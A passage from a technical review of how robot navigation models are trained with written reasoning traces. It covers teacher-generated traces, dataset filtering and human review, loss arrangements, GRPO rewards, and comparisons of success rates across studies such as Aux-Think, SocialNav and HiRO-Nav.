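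The expert may also be wrong. Guo and colleagues reconstructed 2 million paths from public videos of people exploring cities, and some of those people will have crossed on red. In other scenes, both actions are acceptable. It is therefore better to have a person review a mismatched scene than to delete it automatically.

### Filters on the text

Park and colleagues, whose models answer questions about social images, gave their teacher model, GPT-5.2, the correct answer and required it to write a reasoning trace that led to that answer. They then applied their filters for mental-state words, stage order and grounding.

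These filters would help little with the van scene. "A child is behind the van" contains no word for a mental state, so it is allowed in the perception stage. The grounding filter then accepts any conclusion that mentions the child. Comparing the text with the image, using an object detector or a second VLM, would reveal that no child is visible. But it would pass the explanation about the woman in the doorway, because she is in the image.

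The order filter checks only the order in which a trace presents its stages. GPT-5.2 had the answer before it wrote any of them, so it could have worked backwards from that answer and still produced a trace that runs from perception to norm.

### Human review

Song and colleagues had people with driving experience review a random tenth of DriveMind, about 5,000 samples. The reviewers checked whether the descriptions matched the images, whether the reasoning was logically correct, and whether it was consistent with the driver's actual path. They rejected two samples, which GPT-4.1 then rewrote. Song and colleagues conclude that developers can safely skip human review when they expand the dataset.

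These reviewers rejected two of the 5,000 samples, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that they would reject no more than about 0.14 per cent of the whole dataset, or some 70 samples. But two of the three tests are easy to pass, because the descriptions come from nuPlan's annotations and GPT-4.1 had the path in its prompt when it wrote reasoning to fit it.

None of the three tests shows whether the driver braked for the reason given. A reviewer who sees a car slow down near a pedestrian will probably accept the pedestrian as the cause, even if the driver was watching a lorry further ahead. Like the model, the reviewers already know what the driver did, so they are likely to find the same explanations plausible.

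To measure how many errors reviewers miss, developers could take good traces, replace the stated cause with another object in the image, and mix the altered traces into the sample. If reviewers caught only one in ten, the two rejections in DriveMind would imply about 20 bad samples among the 5,000 reviewed and about 200 in the full dataset, which is still a small share. The test would also show whether reviewers can recognise a false cause at all. If they can't, a low rejection rate is little evidence that the traces are correct.

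### Testing the stated cause

Developers have to compare multiple examples to find out whether a cause is real. Suppose 60 traces list a person standing in a doorway as the reason for stopping. A developer can collect every image in the dataset that shows a person standing in a doorway, whatever its trace contains, and count how often the experts stopped. If they stopped in 4 per cent of these images and in 4 per cent of all images, people in doorways are probably not the reason, and the 60 traces should be rechecked.

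This test judges a type of explanation rather than a single trace, so it can miss one false cause among many true ones. It also needs more examples than rare events provide. If vans often park outside shops, a developer has to compare doorways with and without vans to separate the effect of the van from that of the doorway. A cause that passes the test explains only what the expert did, and Song and colleagues' own ablations on DriveMind suggest that the trained policy may not use the same cause.

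It would be simpler to ask the expert for the reason behind each action. An operator who stops a robot could press one of a few buttons, labelled "person", "vehicle", "signal" or "something the camera can't see". Stops and turns are rare enough that this would take little effort. However, it works only for new recordings, and it wouldn't help when the expert is a planner that follows the shortest route, because social reasons play no part in that planner's choices.

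### An order of work

No published dataset combines all of these methods, but they are compatible. A team building reasoning traces for a robot that moves among people could combine them as follows.

1. **Select the scenes first.** Song and colleagues used a square-root rule to keep common scenes from crowding out rare ones. For a dataset of $M$ samples, a scene type with $N_i$ recordings gets

$$n_i = M\,\frac{\sqrt{N_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{N_j}}$$

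If one type has 10,000 recordings and another has 100, this rule reduces the ratio between them from 100:1 to 10:1. Even so, only 301 of DriveMind's 50,000 samples show a car waiting for a pedestrian to cross. A robot that has to give way many times a day needs a larger share of such scenes.

2. **Give the teacher only what the robot will have.** Later frames, exact positions and the expert action stay out of the prompt. They are more useful for checking the trace than for writing it.

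3. **Let the teacher choose, and store its decision.** Once the teacher has seen the answer, nobody can find out what it would have chosen.

4. **Compare the decision with the expert's, and send mismatches to a person.** If the expert made a mistake, the example goes. If both actions are acceptable, the dataset should list both. If the teacher was wrong, the person writes the reason, or the teacher tries again with the expert action in the prompt and the trace carries a label saying so. If the expert reacted to something outside the robot's view, as in the van scene, the text goes. The team then needs a rule for all such scenes, such as slowing down beside parked vans.

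5. **Run the cheap checks on everything.** A program can confirm that the trace ends in one permitted action, discusses no action that is off the list and keeps interpretation out of the description. An object detector can look for the things that the text mentions. Comparing neighbouring traces from the same run would catch a pen that falls over and stands up again by itself.

6. **Have people review a sample that is balanced by action.** A random tenth of DriveMind would contain only about 30 scenes of waiting for a pedestrian. Reviewers should first see only the robot's input and the reasoning, without the expert's path, and the sample should include planted errors.

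7. **Test the common causes across the whole dataset.** Causes that do not predict what experts do should go back to a person before training starts.

8. **Keep the records.** Puthumanaillam and colleagues store the raw model responses, the model names and the prompt versions with their labels. With these, a later user can find every trace that a faulty prompt produced. A label for traces whose teacher had the answer would also let researchers train on the two groups separately and compare the results.

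## Training the model: reasoning before, after or beside the action

Each training example contains the robot's observations, the expert action and the reasoning trace. Developers must decide whether the policy produces the text before the action, after it or as a separate exercise. This choice determines whether the text can affect the robot's movement. Wang and colleagues compared these options and a policy with no text in *Aux-Think*, using the same traces and the same eight-billion-parameter VLM.

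### Four arrangements

Imitation training lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the correct output. The loss is 0.69 if the policy gives the expert action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. In the table, $o$ is everything the policy observes (including its instruction or goal), $a$ is the action and $c$ is the reasoning trace. A star marks an action or trace from the training data.

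| Arrangement | What the model learns | Loss for one example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | $p(a \mid o)$ | $-\log p(a^* \mid o)$ |
| Reason-first | $p(c \mid o)\,p(a \mid o, c)$ | $-\log p(c^* \mid o) - \log p(a^* \mid o, c^*)$ |
| Action-first | $p(a \mid o)\,p(c \mid o, a)$ | $-\log p(a^* \mid o) - \log p(c^* \mid o, a^*)$ |
| Auxiliary reasoning | $p(a \mid o)$ and $p(c \mid o)$, as separate tasks | $-\log p(a^* \mid o) - \log p(c^* \mid o)$ |

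An action-only policy maps the observation directly to an action. A reason-first policy generates reasoning text first, then bases the action on both the observation and that text, so a mistake in the text can cause a wrong movement.

An action-first policy generates tokens from left to right and outputs the action before the explanation, so the text of the explanation can't influence the action. Wang and colleagues suggest that having to explain afterwards may still interfere with the action, for instance by taking up some of the model's capacity. If so, the interference must come from the trained weights or the wording of the prompt, and stopping generation after the action would not remove it.

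With auxiliary reasoning, the policy learns to produce both actions and reasoning traces, but in separate answers. The prompt determines which it produces. The action prompt describes the task and asks for the next move. To get a trace, Wang and colleagues add a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. They use only the action prompt while the robot is moving.

Action-first and auxiliary reasoning have the same action term in the loss, but they generate explanations differently. An action-first policy generates the explanation with the chosen action as input, so the explanation will tend to fit the action. In the auxiliary arrangement, the trace is generated without that input, so it can disagree with the action. Such a disagreement is useful to a supervisor because it is at least a sign that the text may not describe what the robot is doing.

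The full version of auxiliary reasoning in *Aux-Think* has a third task, in which the model reconstructs the written directions from the images of a run. It also predicts several actions ahead, although the robot carries out only the first of them before the model predicts again. For a run with directions $I$ and camera views $v_0, \dots, v_T$, the three losses are

$$L^{\text{Act}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \log p(a^*_{t+k} \mid o_t), \qquad L^{\text{CoT}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(c^*_t \mid o_t), \qquad L^{\text{Ins}} = -\log p(I \mid v_0, \dots, v_T)$$

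and training minimises their sum over all runs. Any benefit from the complete system therefore comes from three additions to the action-only policy, and only one of them is the reasoning trace.

*FantasyVLN* (Zuo, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses two switches in the prompt to turn written reasoning and imagined future views on or off. The model first learns the expert action with both switches off. It then predicts the action again in that mode, and this prediction becomes the target for its actions in the three modes with reasoning. Training moves the actions that follow a trace towards the action chosen without one, not the reverse. This keeps the modes consistent, but it may also teach the model to choose the same action whatever the trace contains.

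### Why the order matters

By the rules of probability, reason-first and action-first are two ways of writing the same joint distribution:

$$p(a, c \mid o) = p(c \mid o)\,p(a \mid o, c) = p(a \mid o)\,p(c \mid o, a)$$

A model that had learned this distribution perfectly would choose each action just as often whether it reasoned before or after acting, if it sampled its traces at random. In practice the order matters, partly because models usually write one likely trace instead of sampling.

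For example, a robot behind a slow walker might write one of three traces. The most likely, at 40 per cent, says that the robot should wait because the walker may turn round. The other two, at 30 per cent each, give different reasons to keep going. An action-first policy keeps going, because that action has a total probability of 60 per cent, while a reason-first policy that writes its most likely trace waits. Here, writing the reason first makes the robot more cautious, but with some other probabilities it would make the robot bolder.

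Another difference is that a reason-first policy learns to predict the action after the teacher's trace $c^*$ rather than its own, a method called teacher forcing. Because the teacher's traces are sound, the policy gets no practice in acting after the flawed traces it will sometimes write.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, work through the consequences for driving models at the carmaker Li Auto. If the model reasons first, the action part of the loss trains it to predict the action from both the observation and the reasoning text, whereas if it acts first, it learns to predict the action from the observation alone. They note that this derivation doesn't prove that reason-first training damages the model's use of images.

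One of their training examples shows why a policy may learn little from the action part. A car has to leave an underground car park. The trace describes an exit sign, determines which turns are legal, and ends with the decision to turn right. The answer that follows is "turn right", with a position. A policy can predict those two words by copying the end of the trace. Suppose it gives them a probability of 0.99 with the trace in view, and would have given them 0.6 from the images alone. The loss on those words is then 0.01 instead of 0.51, which leaves almost nothing to correct. The policy instead learns the decision while learning to write the trace, at the first point where the right turn becomes clear.

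This matters for the traces described earlier whose teacher started from the answer. If such a trace hints at the action in its opening sentence, the policy learns to choose the action there, and the reasoning that follows comes too late to help. Lin and colleagues also wrote a shorter set of traces, and their published example omits the sentence announcing the decision. With that version, the policy has to infer the action from the exit sign and the legal turns by itself.

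### How much of the loss concerns the action

A trace is much longer than an action. With 150 reasoning tokens and 3 action tokens, an unweighted loss has 153 terms, and the action accounts for

$$\frac{3}{150 + 3} \approx 2\%$$

*OctoNav* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) averages the loss over all the tokens of the answer. It is a system for indoor robots whose instructions can mix words, pictures and coordinates. Training begins with actions alone, so every term in the loss concerns movement. Later examples put a reasoning trace before the action, which reduces movement's share of the terms to a few per cent.

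Developers can correct the balance by multiplying the trace part by a weight $w$ below 1:

$$L = -\,w \sum_{j} \log p(c^*_j) \;-\; \sum_{i} \log p(a^*_i)$$

Here $j$ indexes the tokens of the trace and $i$ those of the action, and each probability is conditional on the observation and the tokens before it. Wang and colleagues tried three weights. Their traces are very roughly 330 tokens long, so the table also gives the action's share for that length. The success rates are those they reported for simulated buildings that were not in the training data.

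| Weight on the trace | Action's share, 150-token trace | Action's share, 330-token trace | SR, reason-first | SR, action-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 11.4% | 29.0% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 8% | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 48% | 12.2% | 29.3% |

A weight of 0.1 on the text worked best in both arrangements, although neither did as well as the action-only policy. The reason-first policy may drop at 0.01 because it has to use its own trace and, with so little weight on the text, never learns to write a good one. For action-first, the differences are too small to mean much.

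The share of loss terms is only a rough guide to influence. Once a model has learned stock phrases such as "let me think", their tokens are easy to predict and add almost nothing to the loss, so a few words the model predicts poorly can matter more than a hundred routine ones.

Auxiliary reasoning doesn't automatically solve the balance problem either. If a training program adds up all the terms, as the formulas above do, the long traces still dominate. If it first averages the terms within each example, an action example counts as much as a trace example, so with equal numbers of each, the action's share is half. Two teams could therefore report the same arrangement but train very different policies.

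When the policy outputs a path instead of words, the two parts of the loss are in different units. *VLingNav* combines the squared error of the path with the usual loss on the text, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Wang and colleagues chose this value to suit the sizes of the two losses, so the equal coefficients don't mean that text and movement have equal influence.

### SocialNav's brain and action expert

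Like *Aux-Think*, SocialNav trains on traces as a separate task, but its action expert produces the movement. Guo and colleagues call the VLM the "brain".

1. The brain, a VLM with three billion parameters, processes the recent camera images, the robot's positions and the goal. Its last layer produces a set of features, long lists of numbers that summarise the scene.
2. The action expert, a smaller network with 12 layers, starts from random numbers in place of the next five waypoints.
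3. It corrects those numbers in five rounds, using the features each time, until they form a path.
4. A separate walking controller moves the robot's legs along the path, and new images start the next cycle.

In simplified notation, with $Z$ for the features and $x_s$ for the half-finished path at stage $s$ of the correction, the paper's equations are

$$Z = \pi_{\text{VLM}}(\text{images},\ \text{positions},\ \text{goal}), \qquad (a_1, \dots, a_5) = \pi_{\text{flow}}(x_s, s;\ Z)$$

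The trace $c$ appears in neither, which makes a decision such as "Go Straight" a training label and not a command.

The real robot's cycle rate supports this reading. Guo and colleagues report more than five cycles a second from a cloud server with a single graphics card, or under 200 milliseconds per cycle. A model of this size could hardly write a trace of several hundred tokens in that time.

The correction in the third step uses flow matching, a method for turning random noise into realistic samples. In its standard form, training takes some noise $x_0$ and an expert path $x_1$, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

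$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The network then has to predict the direction from the noise to the expert path:

$$L = \left\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s; Z) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\rVert^2$$

For a single waypoint, the noise might be at (−0.6, 0.2) and the expert's waypoint at (0.4, 1.2), in metres, so the correct direction is (1, 1). If the network has learned this direction, five equal steps of (0.2, 0.2) move the point from the noise to the waypoint. At run time there is no expert path, so the network predicts the direction from the features alone.

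Flow matching is useful when there are several good paths. If experts pass a standing person on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a network that predicts the average path will steer the robot straight into the person. With flow matching, some samples of the starting noise lead to a path on the left and others to a path on the right.

### What each training stage changes

Guo and colleagues trained the system in three stages.

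| Stage | Data | Parts that learn | Frozen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.0 million paths from videos, 1.7 million from simulation, and about 3 million text tasks, of which 825,000 are traces | Everything | None |
| Fine-tuning | 340,000 paths from real robots | Action expert | Brain, including its vision encoder, and the encoder for positions |
| Reinforcement learning | Paths in a simulated city | Action expert | The same |

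Traces make up about 12 per cent of the samples in the first stage, the only stage in which they can have any effect. Learning to write them changes the brain's features, which the action expert learns to use. The other text tasks, marking permitted ground and answering general questions about images, change these features in the same way. The benefit of the whole group of tasks is therefore not evidence about traces in particular.

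Freezing the brain protects what it has learned, but its explanations stop developing while later training continues to change how the robot moves. If the last stage teaches the robot to keep to the middle of the pavement, the brain cannot learn to give this as a reason. When a supervisor asks the finished robot to explain its path, the explanation comes from the first stage of training, although two later stages have changed the path.

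Other two-part systems do connect the text with the path. In *VLingNav*, a small network computes the path from the VLM's internal state at the last token it generated. When the model writes a trace, that token comes after the trace, so the text can affect the movement. It can also affect later movements, because the model adds a short written summary of the scene to its memory and uses it as later input. About 472,000 of the 2.9 million training samples have traces. In most of the others, the model learns only to output a marker for "no reasoning needed" and move.

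In *ABot-N1* (2026), a slow VLM writes a reasoning trace and marks a goal point on the camera image, and a fast controller steers towards that point. An engineer can inspect the point, as with the two tokens in *LightNav-0*, but this point comes with a reason. A change in the reasoning could in principle move the point and therefore change where the robot goes.

### Learning from rewards

Imitation teaches a policy what experts did, without showing it which alternatives would have been worse. Many developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries different outputs and a formula scores them. A popular method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For one situation, the policy produces a group of $G$ answers or paths with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

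$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training then makes the outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. If four paths have rewards of 1.46, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.54, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The method doesn't need an expert to name the right answer, but the rewards must differ, because if all four are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

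Wang and colleagues had little success when they tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on their *Aux-Think* models. Their action-only policy assigned such high probability to its choices that the answers in a group hardly differed. Most outputs from a VLM without imitation training were malformed and couldn't be turned into movements. Policies trained to write traces failed so often that they improved very little over hundreds of steps. Training was also slow, at 600 steps in 48 hours, and they left reinforcement learning out of the final system.

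Guo and colleagues apply GRPO to paths instead of text, and call their version SAFE-GRPO. Once the action expert has its starting noise, its path is normally fixed. To get more variety, they add a small random push during the correction:

$$dx_s = v_\theta(x_s, s; Z)\,ds + \sigma_s\,dw_s$$

The term $dw_s$ is random noise and $\sigma_s$ sets its strength. The features $Z$ stay fixed, so all the paths in a group are answers to the same reading of the scene. The reward for each path has four parts:

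$$R = R_{\text{social}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{expert}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{eff}}$$

The last three favour paths that stay close to the expert's, have steps of even length, and advance as far as the expert did. The social part rewards clearance. A map of the simulated city marks the ground where pedestrians may walk, and for every permitted spot a program computes the distance to the nearest forbidden one. With $\bar d$ for the average of this distance along the robot's path and $\bar d_{\text{expert}}$ for the same average along the expert's,

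$$R_{\text{social}} = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar d - \bar d_{\text{expert}}}{0.5}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A path with the same average clearance as the expert's scores 1.00. Half a metre more clearance raises the score to 1.46, and half a metre less lowers it to 0.54. The expert paths follow the centre lines of the walkways, so on an ordinary pavement it is hard to score much higher than the expert, and the reward in effect favours staying in the middle.

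The clearance term strongly affects compliance, which Guo and colleagues measure as the share of distance travelled on permitted ground, counting failed runs as zero. Compliance was 78.2 per cent before reinforcement learning and 82.5 per cent after training with the full reward. Without the clearance term, it fell to 61.4 per cent, although the success rate was still 84.7 per cent. With only the other three rewards, the robot learned to take shortcuts across ground that was not permitted.

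But the clearance term covers only part of what counts as safe. The map comes from the ground surfaces of the simulated city, so it contains no walking people, and a path that passes very close to somebody loses no clearance. A marked crossing is permitted ground whether its signal is red or green. The term also averages clearance across waypoints, so a path can score well even if it leaves the permitted ground. For example, if the five waypoints have clearances of 2.5, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0 metres, the last one is off the permitted ground, but the average is 1.6 metres. The path scores 1.10, which is higher than the score of an expert who stays 1.5 metres from the edge throughout, although the similarity term would count against it.

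### Which rewards depend on the text

None of the four rewards in SAFE-GRPO depends on a trace. The brain doesn't need to generate one during this stage, and the training doesn't change its ability to generate them.

Other models first learn to write traces and are then rewarded for their results. After imitation learning, Gao and colleagues train *OctoNav* using GRPO with rewards designed for navigation, which is meant to train its thinking. In a final stage, it learns by trial and error in simulated buildings. In *VLingNav*, Wang and colleagues list *Nav-R1* as another navigation model trained with GRPO to improve traces and actions together. When a model reasons before it acts, even a reward for movement alone depends indirectly on the trace, because the trace can change the action.

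*VLingNav* also learns from outcomes. It keeps its successful runs, and when it fails or gets stuck for 15 steps, a shortest-path planner takes over so that the model can learn from the recovery. Success depends on where the robot goes, so the reasoning text affects it only by changing the path. The imitation loss, which still trains the model to write the teacher's traces, has a coefficient of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the reward part.

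*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) briefly trains the model to imitate reasoning traces, then applies GRPO with five rewards for each step, including rewards that depend directly on the written output.

| Reward | What it scores | Depends on the written output? |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Moving closer to the target | Only through the action |
| Collision | Choosing a path the robot can travel | Only through the action |
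| Stop | Ending the run correctly | Only through the action |
| Reasoning value | Whether reasoning goes together with progress towards the target | Yes |
| Format | Valid layout and valid positions | Yes, but not on whether the reasons are true |

The reasoning-value reward encourages the model to reason where that is useful, rather than to make its text and action agree. The model could receive the reward even if its trace accompanied a good approach without causing it.

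Rewarding outcomes also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In the usual form of GRPO for language models, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a robot at a doorway produces eight answers. Five end in "Stay Still" and avoid a porter, while three end in "Go Straight" and bump into him. Training makes all five successful answers more likely, including the reasoning in each, even though one gives a wet floor as the reason for stopping when the floor is dry. The robot gets better at stopping for porters, but it may also learn to give false reasons for stopping.

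## Effects on reaching the goal, and when to reason during a run

In *Aux-Think*, Wang and colleagues trained the same model in four ways and counted how often each version reached its goal. The version that wrote its reasoning before every movement succeeded about a third as often as the version that wrote nothing. Using the traces only as a separate training task raised the success rate. Later studies of driving, manipulation and object search include cases where writing traces during a run helps, depending on how good they are and how often the robot writes them.

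### One model trained four ways

In the R2R-CE test, the robot follows written directions through photorealistic simulated buildings that did not appear in training. At each step it moves forward by 25, 50 or 75 centimetres, turns by 15, 30 or 45 degrees, or stops. All four versions of the eight-billion-parameter model learned only from R2R-CoT-320k.

| Arrangement | SR | Came close enough to the goal at some point | SPL | Average final distance from goal | Average time |
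|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 35.1% | 43.7% | 30.2 | 7.78 m | 1.25 s |
| Reason-first | 11.4% | 19.3% | 8.6 | 9.23 m | 30.62 s |
| Action-first | 29.0% | 35.1% | 23.8 | 8.59 m | 28.97 s |
| Auxiliary reasoning | 41.3% | 47.6% | 35.8 | 7.09 m | 1.25 s |

The third column helps to separate robots that got lost from robots that failed to stop in the right place. The reason-first policy mostly got lost, with about 81 per cent of its runs never coming near the goal. It was also worse at stopping, succeeding in 59 per cent of the runs that came near the goal, compared with 80 per cent for the action-only policy.

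Wang and colleagues don't define the average time, but the figures are consistent with the time for a single decision. The reason-first policy takes 29 seconds longer than the action-only one, which is about 0.09 seconds per token for a trace of roughly 330 tokens.

Auxiliary reasoning raised the action-only success rate by 6.2 points without adding any time. In the same study, Wang and colleagues achieved an equal gain without any traces by training a policy to predict its next three actions instead of one. That policy succeeded in 41.4 per cent of runs, which makes the gain from auxiliary reasoning harder to interpret.

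Predicting two actions gave a success rate of only 35.8 per cent, and predicting four gave 36.4. Either predicting three actions works better, or success rates vary by several points between training runs. One figure for each setting isn't enough to tell which. If training runs do vary that much, part of the gain from the traces could also be due to chance.

The gains from different training tasks also overlap. The success rate rose from 41.3 to 44.2 per cent when the model also learned to reconstruct the directions, and to 46.0 per cent when it predicted three actions as well. Predicting three actions added 6.3 points on its own but only 1.8 on top of the text tasks.

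The full system reached 54.8 per cent with 1.6 million extra training samples. NaVILA, a navigation model for legged robots that writes no reasoning, reached 54.0 per cent with 2.77 million. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that training on reasoning traces reduces the amount of data needed. The evidence is weak because the two systems differ in much more than traces, and NaVILA took more direct routes (SPL 49.0 against 46.9).

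### Why reasoning first did so badly

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reasoning traces covering positions off the expert's route. Once a robot strays, it is more likely to generate incorrect reasoning, which leads to another wrong movement and takes it further off the route.

Errors that add up over a run can certainly produce a gap of this size. Suppose a run takes 50 decisions, each decision has the same chance $e$ of a serious mistake, and one serious mistake ruins the run:

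$$\text{SR} = (1-e)^{50}$$

A success rate of 35.1 per cent then corresponds to an error rate of 2.1 per cent per decision, and a success rate of 11.4 per cent to an error rate of 4.2 per cent. Writing the reasoning first would only have to add about two mistakes per hundred decisions to cause the whole drop. An open-loop test with a few hundred images could easily miss a difference that small.

It is less clear that straying from the route is the cause. Both policies that write during the run succeed much less often in longer episodes, with success approaching zero beyond 70 steps. This fits the explanation, but the formula predicts the same fall for any policy with a constant error rate. At 4.2 per cent per decision, a run of 70 decisions would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, even if the robot reasoned just as well off the route as on it. The explanation also requires straying to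 damage the written reasoning more than it damages a direct choice of action. The comparison by length can't test this because it leaves out the action-only policy, which learned from the same expert paths and has the same gap in its training.

Developers could check this by starting the robot beside the route and measuring how much each policy's performance drops. They could also grade the traces on and off the route, or add training traces for positions after a wrong turn. Wang and colleagues report no such test of the reason-first policy, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

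One of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests another possible cause, which is that both policies may have misread the image. The robot should have turned right by 15 degrees. The reason-first policy wrote that it had not yet crossed the room, then moved forward by 75 centimetres. The action-first policy made the same mistake, then wrote that there was no obvious door or archway. Wang and colleagues attribute both mistakes to flawed reasoning, but the action-first policy had chosen its action before it wrote its explanation.

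### Driving models at three levels of preparation

Lin and colleagues at Li Auto tested whether the value of traces depends on how good the model already is. They took one model design with about seven billion parameters and stopped its general training at three points, producing versions of the same size that were not equally well prepared. They then trained each version on the driving tasks, with or without traces before the action.

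Both tasks are open-loop tests. In one, the model looks at an image from an underground car park and picks the direction that leads to the exit, a lift hall, or a given area or floor. The score is F1, on about 5,000 test samples. In the other, the model predicts five waypoints towards a target on an open road, and the score is the average distance between its waypoints and the recorded ones, on about 16,000 samples.

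| Preparation | F1, no traces | F1, reason-first | Path error, no traces | Path error, reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic link between images and language | 63.73 | 68.89 | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| General driving data added | 70.40 | 69.13 | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Signs and markings for parking added | 73.49 | 72.14 | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

Traces helped the weakest version a great deal and slightly hurt the other two. Lin and colleagues suggest that text compensates for poor image understanding but interferes once the model can go directly from image to action. The F1 scores fit this explanation well, but the path errors fit it less well, because traces increased them most for the middle version and hardly at all for the best-prepared one.

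When the best-prepared version gave the action before the reasoning, it scored 74.50, higher than both the reason-first version and the version without traces. Its path error was 1.80 metres, an improvement of two or three centimetres.

Two separately trained models differ in their weights as well as in output order, so Lin and colleagues trained one model on an even mixture of both orders and used the prompt to select between them. With the same weights, the model scored 74.04 when it gave the action first and 71.71 when it gave the reasoning first. This is their best evidence that reasoning first hurts performance during use, and not only in training. Their abstract also mentions a test in which a model trained only to reason first has to act first, but they publish no result for it.

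Better traces removed the disadvantage. For the improved set, rules determined the decision from a map of the relevant signs and markings, and a language model then turned that logic into a short text. This cut the average trace from about 130 characters to 75 and irrelevant details from 4.2 per trace to 0.3.

| Best-prepared driving model | F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| No traces | 73.49 | 1.82 m |
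| Reason-first, original traces | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| Reason-first, improved traces | 73.85 | 1.74 m |
| Action-first, original traces | 74.50 | 1.80 m |

Lin and colleagues still recommend acting first. Good traces are expensive to produce, and wrong reasoning can lead a reason-first policy to a bad decision, as they showed by replacing its traces with wrong ones. But the improved reason-first model performed best on paths, so generating text before the action isn't harmful in itself. They did not train an action-first model on the improved traces, and such a model might have performed even better.

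The shorter traces also show a risk for robots that move among people. In the published car park example, the original text includes a statement that there are no pedestrians or other obstacles, and the improved text omits it. This omission makes sense when the score depends only on the direction, but a pavement robot trained on such traces would get no practice in checking for people.

### The disagreement about acting first

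Compared with an action-only policy, acting before writing out the reasoning lowered success by 6.1 points in *Aux-Think* and raised F1 by 1.0 point in the car parks. Because the reasoning follows the action, training probably caused these differences.

One difference is that *Aux-Think* measures complete runs, while the driving tests measure single predictions. Long runs magnify small losses, but they would not turn a gain into a loss unless acting first was especially harmful in the unfamiliar positions that only a closed-loop test reaches.

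Lin and colleagues also report a closed-loop test of robot-arm manipulation. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, attempted each of 90 simulated household tasks ten times, with up to 400 steps per attempt. It succeeded in 62.0 per cent of attempts without traces, 67.1 per cent with the reasoning first and 69.2 per cent with the action first, so acting first doesn't always lower the success rate in long runs.

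These figures don't firmly establish a benefit either. With 900 attempts per version, the 2.1-point gap between the two orders has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues took the 62.0 figure from earlier work by other researchers, so the conditions may not match exactly. They also excluded attempts in which the arm never moved, without saying how many. If one version froze more often than another, excluding those attempts would have inflated its score more.

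Model strength is a poor explanation for the conflict with the driving results. The model behind *Aux-Think* had general training on images and text but none in navigation, which makes it more like the less prepared driving models. The driving results suggest that reasoning first should have helped it, but its success rate fell by 23.7 points. The action-first results can't be compared in this way, because Lin and colleagues tried that order only on their best-prepared driving model.

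Trace quality is the most likely cause. The long traces in *Aux-Think* contain staged hesitation and guessed reasons. The driving traces average 130 tokens, and their writer started from signs and markings that a separate model had found in the image. Lin and colleagues varied the quality of the text while keeping the model and task the same, and F1 rose by 1.7 points.

However, they did this only for reason-first policies, and nobody has shown that better text also improves a policy that acts before it writes. Length alone probably isn't the problem, since giving the text less weight in training barely helped action-first policies in *Aux-Think*. To test whether better text helps, a team could train action-first policies on both kinds of traces with the same model, then score them on single images and on complete runs.

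### Writing only at some steps

The policies described so far write out their reasoning at every step or not at all. *HiRO-Nav* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot write out its reasoning only when it is unsure what to do. Its three-billion-parameter model searches simulated houses for an object in 200 tasks of up to 600 steps each.

They measure uncertainty as entropy, calculated from the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gives to each possible first token of its action:

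$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the model assigns two options probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.20. With 70 and 30 per cent it is 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.6 that Zhao and colleagues chose. About 30 per cent of actions exceed the threshold, typically where the robot could enter a new room or has come close to the object and must decide whether to stop.

The robot first chooses an action without text. If the entropy is above the threshold, it discards that action, writes a trace and chooses again. It can write at most one trace every five steps.

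Zhao and colleagues ran the same model with four rules for when to write out its reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The efficiency score works like SPL but counts steps instead of metres.

| When the robot writes | SR before | SR after | Efficiency after | Tokens per step after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.5% | 70.0% | 48.8 | 3.6 |
| Every fifth step | 60.0% | 78.5% | 46.7 | 17.3 |
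| Every step | 21.0% | 34.5% | 15.6 | 70.4 |
| When unsure | 59.5% | 81.0% | 57.2 | 13.5 |

Writing some reasoning clearly worked better than writing none. After reinforcement learning, the policy that wrote reasoning when its uncertainty was high found the object in 22 more tasks than the policy that wrote none. Its advantage over writing on a simple timer is much less certain. The 2.5-point gap is five tasks out of 200, and the timer was ahead by one task before reinforcement learning. The last stage of training also used the uncertainty rule and not the timer, which may have favoured that rule. The gain in efficiency is more convincing because it appeared before reinforcement learning (48.9 against 40.3).

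Having the robot write out its reasoning at every step halved the success rate, much as in *Aux-Think*. The training data may partly explain this, because Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write traces only for high-entropy steps. A robot that reasons at every step therefore often reasons about routine situations, for which it has no example traces.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a timer also ignores uncertainty. Many of its traces should fall on routine steps too, yet it raised success by 8.5 points. Perhaps a robot on a timer can recover from a bad trace during the four silent steps that follow, while a robot that writes at every step goes straight from one bad trace to the next. The uncertainty rule also needed the five-step limit. Without it, the robot kept meeting uncertain steps, wrote too often and struggled to beat the silent policy.

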